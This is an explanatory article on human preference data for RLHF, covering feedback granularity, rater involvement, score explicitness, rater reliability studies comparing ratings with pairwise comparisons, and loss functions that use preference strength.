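# Granularity, rater involvement and score explicitness in human preference data for RLHF

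## What are granularity, rater involvement and score explicitness?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, which is usually the case. For example, most readers can tell which of two summaries is clearer, but hardly anyone could define clarity in code. The method grew out of research on robots and game-playing programs and became a standard stage in training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

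Raters are people who judge, mark or correct a model's answers. They may score an answer out of five, pick the better of two, rank several, underline a false sentence or rewrite it. These formats differ in how much text one label covers (granularity), how much of the text the rater contributes (rater involvement), and whether the data contains a score or someone has to infer one (score explicitness). The differences matter because of how the labels are used afterwards.

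### From a judgement to a trained model

The process has four steps. In the first, the model in training, which the field calls the policy, receives a prompt and produces two or more answers. Suppose the prompt is "What are the three most common gases in the atmosphere?" and the policy returns these:

- Answer A: "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon. Together they make up more than 99.9% of dry air."
- Answer B: "The three most common gases are nitrogen, oxygen and argon. Oxygen makes up about 78% of dry air."

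Both lists are right. The second sentence of B is false, since the 78% belongs to nitrogen and oxygen makes up about 21%.

Raters then judge the answers, and a careful rater will prefer A. In the third step, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like that answer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, which is to copy the language model and give the copy a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

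Raters are not involved in that last step, so a limited number of human judgements can guide training on any number of new answers. But this training optimises the policy for a prediction of what people like, so the policy also learns the reward model's errors.

In practice, developers repeat these steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents the procedure as a loop that alternates between reward learning and policy training. One reason for the repetition is that labels become less useful as the model changes. Each model has its own phrasing and mistakes, so judgements of one model's answers transfer imperfectly to another. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises collecting labels on answers from the current model or a closely related one, and counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's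 Llama 2.

### How a label becomes a number to minimise

A rater who prefers A to B has supplied a choice, and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

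Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 does not by itself mean "good".

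A rating, which is a score for one answer by itself, needs no such bridge. If the rater gave B 2 points out of 5, the developer can train the reward model to reproduce the number $s = 2$ by ordinary regression:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2$$

For a rating of 2, the squared error is 2.25 if the model predicts 3.5 and zero if it predicts 2. Ratings can also be given in words. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a project that mapped categories such as "good action" and "bad action" to numbers and then ran the regression. Ratings fix the scale of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined, but this means taking each rater's use of the scale at face value. Other losses fall between the regression and comparison losses and use how strongly a rater preferred one answer.

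Two shortcuts recur in the experiments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces $r$ in the pairwise loss with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Best-of-n samples n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

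### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Researchers often compare feedback formats by the benchmark score, usually an accuracy, of the reward model that each format produced. In RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, each of 2,985 prompts comes with a better and a worse answer. The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct if it gives the better one a higher score, so guessing earns 50%. Developers had previously tested reward models on raters' choices held back from training, where disagreement among the raters limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%. Lambert and colleagues instead chose pairs with a checkable reason for the verdict, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact.

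Reward models soon did well on that test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version, and the best model in the 2025 results scored 84.1%.

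High benchmark accuracy is good evidence that a reward model can pick the best of several sampled answers, but poor evidence that it will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 sampled answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the picks. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality, and some of the top scorers barely helped because they derived from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that among top models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with lower performance after RLHF.

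Developers now tend to report results on several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five. One is RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects a subtle error when length, formatting or style favor the flawed response. Another is PPE, a collection that covers both real human preferences and objective correctness.

These benchmarks almost entirely test whether a reward model ranks answers in the right order. A model that has learned how much worse B is than A, or which sentence of B is false, gets credit only if that knowledge also improves its ranking. RewardBench 2 has a partial exception in its questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score there depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Comparisons of rich and plain formats on these benchmarks will therefore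 probably miss some of what the rich format adds.

### The three axes

Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by six attributes, including granularity, involvement and explicitness. Their classification is meant for robots and games as much as for language, so its units need some adapting for language data.

The survey distinguishes three levels of granularity, which are the episode, the segment and the step. An episode is one complete run of behaviour, which for a chatbot usually means a whole response. A step is a single action, which for a language model means adding one token (a word or a piece of one). A segment is anything in between, such as a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph. People who work on mathematical reasoning also talk about "steps", but they mean a line or two of a solution, which is a segment in the survey's terms.

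Raters have plenty of context when they label a large unit, but the training algorithm must then determine which parts of the response raised or lowered the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Smaller units ease that problem but are tedious to label. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a compromise in which raters judge single steps but see them in batches from the same episode, so they still have context.

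Rater involvement also has three levels. A rater who prefers A to B is only observing. One who corrects the false sentence in B is writing jointly with the model, which Kaufmann and colleagues call co-generative involvement, and one who writes a new answer is active. Observing takes the least effort, partly because people can judge answers they couldn't write themselves. It also lets the developer choose which answers raters judge, and so focus their time where the reward model is least certain. But a written answer contains far more information than a click, so developers often combine the two, starting with human-written examples and then refining the model with judgements.

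"Explicitness" has two meanings. Kaufmann and colleagues call feedback explicit if the person gave it as feedback, and implicit if it was a by-product of something the person was doing for other reasons. The word can also refer to whether the data contains a number or only an order. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, treats the two separately. It sorts labels by form into ordinal (an order), cardinal (a score) and linguistic (comments and corrections), and covers deliberate and incidental feedback when it discusses where a signal comes from.

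Whether feedback is a number or an order is independent of whether the person meant to give it. A rater who gives B 2 out of 5 deliberately supplies a number, and one who picks A deliberately supplies an order. A user who sees both answers and copies only A into an essay reveals an order without intending to give feedback. The number of seconds the user spent reading A is also unintended feedback. Score explicitness, as a single axis, runs from data with a stated score, through data with only an order, to behaviour from which a developer has to infer the judgement.

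A single number in the data file can record either a rating of one answer or a comparison of two. Lambert describes a common five-point comparison scale on which 1 means that A is much better than B, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. A score on this scale doesn't show whether either answer is good. Developers may also discard some of the detail they collect. Lambert notes that an early Anthropic project collected preferences on an eight-point scale but trained its reward model only on which side of the middle the rater had chosen.

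Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, classify the same kinds of feedback along nine dimensions and draw the distinctions differently. In place of involvement, they consider what the person intends (to evaluate, instruct or describe, or nothing in particular) and whether the feedback concerns behaviour that the person saw or only imagined. Corrections are also classified differently. Kaufmann and colleagues treat a correction as feedback on a single piece of behaviour, though they grant that it can be read as a comparison. Metz and colleagues treat it as relative, because the new text is compared with the old.

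The sharpest disagreement is over written comments. If a rater types "the oxygen figure is wrong" under answer B, Kaufmann and colleagues count the comment as explicit because the rater meant it as feedback. Metz and colleagues classify natural language as implicit because a computer can't use it directly, as it can a button press, and another model has to interpret it first. Metz's test is more useful for estimating engineering work, and Kaufmann's is more useful for deciding how confident to be that the rater was trying to teach.

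Metz and colleagues also separate feedback that a person volunteers from feedback that a system requests. Paid raters label whatever they are given, while users choose when to click a feedback button such as thumbs-down. Because users' clicks tend to collect on very good and very bad answers, a developer who treats them as a representative sample will draw the wrong conclusions. Silence may also be informative, since a user who could have objected but didn't may have been content.

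### One question in six formats

To show a ranked list, the gases example needs a third answer. Let answer C be "Mostly nitrogen and oxygen," which is true but names only two gases when the question asked for three. If the same rater worked in each of six formats, a data file might hold the following.

| Format | Data record | Granularity | Rater involvement | Score explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
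| Rating | A: 5 out of 5. B: 2 out of 5 | Whole response | Observed | A number for each answer |
| Pairwise comparison | Chosen: A. Rejected: B | Whole response | Observed | Order only |
| Comparison with preference strength | Chosen: A. Rejected: B. Strength: 2 out of 3 | Whole response | Observed | Order, plus a number for the gap |
| Ranked list | A, then C, then B | Whole response | Observed | Order only |
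| Span label | B, characters 61 to 97: factual error | Span (here one sentence) | Observed | A type of fault, with no number |
| Edit | B, second sentence: replace "Oxygen" with "Nitrogen" | Whole response read, one word changed | Co-generative | Order only, if one assumes that the new version is better |

All six are deliberate, so all are explicit in Kaufmann's sense. Some placements are debatable. Kaufmann and colleagues classify corrections as episode-level because the rater normally must read the whole response before correcting it, but this correction changes only a single word. The ranking is also partly a matter of taste. This rater thought a false statement was worse than a missing gas, but another could reasonably have put B above C.

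The comparison record conveys the least. The rater may have preferred A because they noticed the false sentence in B, but A is also shorter and does not repeat the question. A reward model that sees many pairs like this one could learn to favor short answers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on this weakness: each comparison conveys so little that a reward model can attach the reward to a feature that merely happened to accompany the better answer. The span label removes most of the doubt about B, though the developer must still decide how many points to deduct for a factual error. The edit also supplies the right word, and it yields a pair, the old B and the new B, that differ only in that word.

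A rating also doesn't show the reasons behind it. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that calls Portuguese food the best in the world and a machine translation that calls it the worst. The example score is 0.7, which seems fairly good, but marking the errors shows a major accuracy error on "worst" and a minor fluency error elsewhere.

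Some formats can be converted into others, mostly in one direction. The ratings above imply that A beats B, and developers do build comparison data this way. Lambert describes pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. A ranked list of m answers gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs, three in this case. But a developer who collects only comparisons can't recover the other records, such as the ratings 5 and 2 or the word "Oxygen", unless the raters go back to the same answers.

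### Where human labels still enter

People now supply only part of the signal. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and label correct solutions as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. Programs can also check whether a response follows instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g". For other tasks, a language model can judge the responses, often by applying a list of written principles. AI judges also label benchmark data. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer, kept the label only where they agreed, and checked a sample by hand.

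The leading models still use human judgement, as far as their developers' documents show. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text sources, though preference data can come from AI judges as well as from people. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, Anthropic describes hiring workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any format in the table.

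Lambert (2026) says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He says much of the other human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. He knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their collection methods. The largest recent human preference datasets to accompany released models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Research on feedback formats outside the big companies therefore relies on a few public datasets, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies of new RLHF methods use simulated raters instead of people.

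## Do raters judge more reliably when they score or when they compare?

Researchers who have collected both scores and comparisons on the same material have found comparisons to be only slightly more reliable or no more reliable, and the result depends on how they clean the labels. Even so, researchers often assume that people compare more reliably than they score.

Ratings are reliable when different raters give an item the same label and when a rater who sees the item again repeats the earlier label. Researchers usually measure this with Krippendorff's alpha or a kappa statistic, which equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raters can agree and still be wrong, so a high value doesn't mean the labels are correct.

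### The case for each format

Raters who compare responses don't need to share a scale. Suppose two raters score the responses about atmospheric gases. A strict rater gives A 3 out of 5 and B 1, while a lenient one gives them 5 and 4. They disagree about both scores but agree that A is better, which is all a comparison would record. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out this approach in 1927. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which comparing made teachers' assessment of pupils' writing more consistent.

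Real raters do differ in this way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Each specialist scored only one of three kinds of painting, so some of the spread may come from the paintings.

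A developer can correct for much of this by standardising the scores rater by rater. If rater $k$ gives a response the score $s$, the standardised score is

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is that rater's average score and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of their scores. Say the strict rater averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the lenient rater averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then A's scores of 3 and 5 both become +1, and B's scores of 1 and 4 both become −1. The correction needs enough scores from each rater for a stable average, and it assumes that all the raters saw a similar mix of responses. A rater who happened to receive mostly bad responses would look strict, and standardising would hide the fact that the responses were bad.

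Ratings also supply the fixed scale that comparisons lack, so a developer can compare scores across prompts. To measure the benefit, Zhao and colleagues converted their specialists' comparisons into scores by two statistical methods and anchored both to a few paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, versus 0.28 without the anchors.

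### Scoring and comparing the same translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied both formats from the raters' judgments through to the trained system. They used 400 pairs of German-to-English machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 compared them in pairs and could state no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to check the raters' self-consistency.

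Two reward models were then trained on the students' labels, one by regression on the standardised scores and one with the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. A good reward model should give higher scores to translations that need fewer edits to match a human reference, so the table shows how strongly each model's scores correlated with the amount of editing needed. The last row gives the translation system's BLEU score after reinforcement learning, which measures overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale. The system scored 27.0 before reinforcement learning.

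| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.23, or 0.28 when standardised | 0.24 |
| Agreement after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51, with 8 of 16 raters left | 0.39, with 5 of 14 left |
| Agreement after dropping the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Self-consistency (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
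| BLEU after training | 28.1 | 27.8 |

With all the raters included, agreement was about the same in both formats. The students' repeat judgments were more consistent when comparing, but with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). They also found comparing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 and scoring 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who scored had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared had trouble when two translations were similar or similarly bad.

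Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs of similar length whose quality differed most by an automatic measure. Those wide gaps should have made the better option in each pair easy to spot, so it is more surprising that raters agreed no more when comparing than when scoring.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), a later overview, used these results to argue for ratings. It criticised "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons and cited the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that people score more reliably than they compare. But the 2018 analysis used different cut-offs for the two figures, keeping anyone whose self-consistency reached 0.49 when scoring but requiring 0.66 when comparing. The overview also attributes the 0.39 to the removal of disputed translations, when it came from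 the removal of raters. Removing disputed translations instead makes comparisons slightly more reliable than ratings, so the result depends on which filter is used.

The better results from training on ratings are also weak evidence about reliability. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human labels with ones a formula computed from reference translations, removing human inconsistency, training on ratings still did better by about the same margin (28.2 BLEU against 27.8). Ratings may have produced better results because a set of scores contains more information than a set of choices. Cleaner ratings also didn't help much. Dropping half the scorers raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51, but the reward model's correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.23 and the translation system stayed at 28.1 BLEU. One likely reason is that the filter removed half the raters' work as well as the noise.

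### When scores and choices contradict each other

If ratings and comparisons measured the same opinion, we could predict one from the other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored each response on its own from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the responses in each pair, with "equal" as an option. Four people labelled each item, and the analysis combined the labels of three.

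For human raters, the order implied by the ratings differed from the comparison result in 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's tables give 59.4% for people and 58% for the AI rater, GPT-3.5, but its introduction reverses the two figures.) Most of these mismatches involved a tie. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

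Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked one rater's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. But labels combined from three raters should be steadier than one rater's, so the format may still have had its own effect.

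Bansal and colleagues think raters attend to different qualities when they score than when they compare. Their evidence is a handful of written explanations, which they summarise inconsistently. According to the abstract, people score dense responses higher but look for accuracy when comparing. But in the example the paper discusses at length, the people who compared preferred the dense response, and the people who scored it marked it down.

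The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. Human judges evaluated the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses directly, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2% and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. When they scored responses separately, the ratings model's picks gained 5 points over Alpaca alone and the comparison model's picks gained 4.3.

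Each format did better on its own kind of test, but only the first difference is substantial. The second is less than one point, and a win rate measured on 553 prompts has a margin of error of several points. Bansal and colleagues trained the reward models on GPT-3.5's labels because they had too few human ones. People acted only as judges at the end, so the experiment can't show which format gets better training data from human raters.

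### A dataset in which they mostly match

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a much closer match in data that NVIDIA had bought from the labelling company Scale AI. Each rater scored two responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The same rater then said which response was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and wrote a justification. Raters could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder for differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

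Three to five raters judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues recorded each preference as a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three labels were more than two points apart. In the remaining data, the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores.

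Several choices brought the formats together here that had kept them apart in the Alpaca study:

- **The raters.** The same person gave both labels, and had just written down two scores when the time came to choose. Most people would avoid contradicting themselves on the same screen. In the Alpaca study, different people worked in each format.
- **Ties.** Crowdworkers in the Alpaca study could call a pair equal, and a whole-number scale produces equal scores easily. A tie in one format alone counted as a mismatch.
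- **The cleaning.** Keeping the three closest labels removes outliers, and discarding scattered pairs removes many of the hard cases.
- **The measure.** A correlation gives credit for near misses. A pair with equal scores and a slight preference barely lowers it, but counts as a full mismatch when the test is whether the two labels are identical.

Scores and preferences also matched less closely when the two responses were close in quality. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point scale, which is plausible, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good.

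But the procedure could also create some of these preferences. If raters saw no difference, had no tie option and picked "slightly better" for one side at random, three raters would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. With five raters, at least three always pick the same side, so keeping the three closest labels would always produce a "consistent" preference. Some of the 45.5% is probably real, but finding out how much would require a repeat with new raters.

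The agreement figures need the same caution. Before any cleaning, the raters' agreement was 0.489 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and discarding pairs with scattered labels raised it to 0.843. In some of the remaining pairs, the average preference rounded to zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second. Dropping these pairs, which made up 22% of the data, raised kappa to 0.878.

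This process did not make the raters more reliable. If five raters give 2, 2, 2, 1 and −3, the cleaned data contains three identical labels and omits the rater who thought the other response was much better. The cleaned labels may well be good for training, and reward models trained on them scored well on RewardBench, but 0.489 better reflects how far the raters agreed. Wang and colleagues also point out that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for the dataset's helpfulness scores. That doesn't show that comparing is more reliable, because removing the pairs nearest to a tie makes agreement easier.

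### The same people in both formats

More recent studies have had the same people use both formats, with less data cleaning. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots based on Llama 3.1 side by side, then rank the four conversations and score each from 0 to 100.

People's scores and rankings often differed, even though they gave both in one sitting. The conversation a person scored highest was also first in their ranking 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.57. If few scores were tied, people put about 78% of pairs in the same order both times. This is higher than the two in three for decisive pairs in the Alpaca study, as one would expect when the same people give both scores and rankings. It is still well below the near-perfect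 match that the HelpSteer2 correlation might suggest.

In one respect the scores were more useful than the rankings. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a model tuned to each individual beat one tuned on everybody's preferences together. The scores showed a small but statistically significant lead of 1.46 points out of 100 for the individual version, while the rankings showed no significant difference. A person who slightly prefers one conversation can score the two 71 and 69, but a ranking records slight and strong preferences the same way. The scores' advantage was narrow, though, because a simple choice between the models' first responses also came close to detecting the difference.

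Zhao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Their specialists scored 150 paintings, rested for two days and then compared the paintings in pairs. Zhao and colleagues also used each specialist's scores to infer which painting in each pair they preferred, so that agreement could be measured on the same pairs for both formats. Kappa was 0.37 for the actual comparisons and 0.31 for the inferred ones. All five specialists in a group agreed on 42% of pairs in the actual comparisons and 29% in the inferred ones. The advantage was largest for overall quality and for "conception", the mood or idea of a painting, where the scoring guide left the most room for interpretation.

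These specialists had reference paintings on screen to show what each score meant, so a vague scale is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But they always scored first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time in total, while the ratings took 7. Judging a painting is also quite different from checking a chatbot's response for errors.

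Comparing has a smaller advantage for text. Song and colleagues had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, or choosing the better of two. The same three translators assessed each translation under all three methods. For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22 for single translations, 0.25 for side-by-side marking and 0.24 for choosing the better one. For English to German, the figures were 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24.

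Simply choosing the better of two translations barely improved on judging them one at a time. The one large gain came when translators saw both versions but still marked the errors. Song and colleagues suggest that marking the errors made the decision clearer, and that translators looking at one version at a time often flagged a mistake in one translation and missed the same mistake in the other. Seeing two responses together may therefore matter more than whether the rater ends with a choice or a score. The results are not conclusive, because the single-translation labels date from a year earlier and Song and colleagues describe the overall gains in agreement as not significant. They had also picked translation systems of similar quality, which makes it hard to choose a winner.

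In the Alpaca study, Bansal and colleagues also collected scores from raters who saw both responses together. These scores implied a different order from the separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same mismatch as between scores and comparisons. Either people judge differently when they see an alternative, or any two rounds of labels on these responses would differ about that much. The study did not collect labels twice in the same format, which could have separated the two explanations.

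### When raters judge the same thing twice

The same rater can score near-identical exchanges very differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the original PRISM dataset for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

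Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people often have no real opinion about such a reply and give it a score because the task requires one. Another possible explanation is that the scores were partly comparisons. PRISM participants scored up to four models' opening responses to a prompt, so a plain greeting may have received 100 beside three worse replies and 10 beside three better ones. If so, a developer who treats the scores as absolute will read too much into them.

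Psychologists have also known since 1971 that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this as evidence that people form many preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. On that view, some contradictions between scores and comparisons arise because the two formats ask different questions, not because raters make mistakes. Collecting more labels would average out careless errors but would not remove these contradictions.

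Comparisons are just as unreliable when the responses are similar. *Compare without Despair* (2024) sorts prompts by how easily people can tell two models' outputs apart. Where the outputs were hardest to distinguish, most sets of human comparisons were inconsistent, and people's preferences depended on which sample they saw from each model. Personal taste also makes comparisons less reliable. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three raters picked winners from the same conversations, and their pairwise kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. The same raters agreed more on a separate two-way judgement, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.51.

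*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Ten people redid 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers left the "slightly better" pairs out when they tested their models.

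## What is gained by recording how much better a response is?

Recording preference strength gives a reward model information that a bare choice lacks, but most gains researchers have measured so far are small. A choice records that one response beat another, but not whether the rejected response was dangerous or just clumsy. This difference matters whenever training improves some responses at the expense of others.

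### Inferring strength from how often a response wins

A developer can run the Bradley-Terry model backwards, to get a score gap from a win rate. If a share $p$ of raters prefer response A to response B, the implied gap is

$$r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 88 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is two points, and with 99 it is 4.6.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so if A wins, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains why training usually produces usable scores anyway. A neural network gives similar scores to similar responses, so in effect it pools the labels of similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each labelled once, in which one response gets a figure wrong and the other doesn't, and the accurate response wins 88 of them. A network that treats these pairs alike will learn a gap of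 about two points. In the paper's simulations, where the true scores were known, a plain Bradley-Terry model partly recovered the sizes of the gaps.

Pooling doesn't always keep the gaps reasonable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry reward model for eight passes over NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data and tested it on RewardBench. When the model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. Taken literally, a 20-point gap means raters would pick the lower-scored response about once in 485 million comparisons.

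Pooling also can't connect things that raters never compare. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out that if raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the labels don't show how a good poem should score against a good program.

A more basic objection is that a response's win rate measures how easily people notice a difference, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large.

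### Using stated strength in training

Raters can simply say how much better the chosen response is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta turned each grade into a number $m$, called the margin, and subtracted it from the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by $m$ when they trained on the HelpSteer2 preferences. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the two losses are

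$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta}\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = m\,\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

For a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the plain loss is 0.31. The margin loss is $\log(1+e^{2}) \approx 2.13$. The scaled loss is three times the plain loss, or 0.94. The table adds two other cases.

| Loss | Gap 1, strength 3 | Gap 1, strength 1 | Gap 3, strength 3 |
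|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The margin loss treats the grades as distances on the score scale. When the gap reaches 3 on a pair with strength 3, the loss is still 0.69, the same as the plain loss for two equal scores, so training keeps widening the gap. The labels don't determine how large the margins should be. Meta tried two sets of margins, one of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the other a third of that size. Both raised accuracy on Meta's own test data by about half a point. The margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two clusters, one high and one low. Meta considered this a reason to work on calibration, because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

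The scaled loss treats a label of strength 3 as if the same pair appeared three times in the data, without requiring any particular gap between the two rewards. It therefore assumes that one "much better" is worth three "slightly betters". The effect is clearest when similar pairs have different winners. Suppose raters compare an accurate but dull response with a lively but wrong one in four pairs, and each kind wins twice. The raters call the accurate responses "much better" when they win and the lively ones only "slightly better". Under the plain loss, the wins balance and the reward gap is zero. Under the scaled loss, the accurate responses get six of the eight weighted wins, or 75%, and the gap is 1.1.

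Developers can also read the grades as percentages. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) recommends that the instructions to raters attach a figure such as 70% to "slightly better". Training then moves the gap between the two responses' rewards towards $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, whereas a choice recorded without a grade would push the gap towards infinity. The percentage is meant to reflect how a wider population would choose, which one rater may not be good at guessing.

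Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by intuition. They instead learn the cut-offs between grades along with the scores, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. For the top grade, their main loss is the margin loss with a margin learned from the data. For the middle grades, it also penalises score gaps that are too large, which the margin and scaled losses never do.

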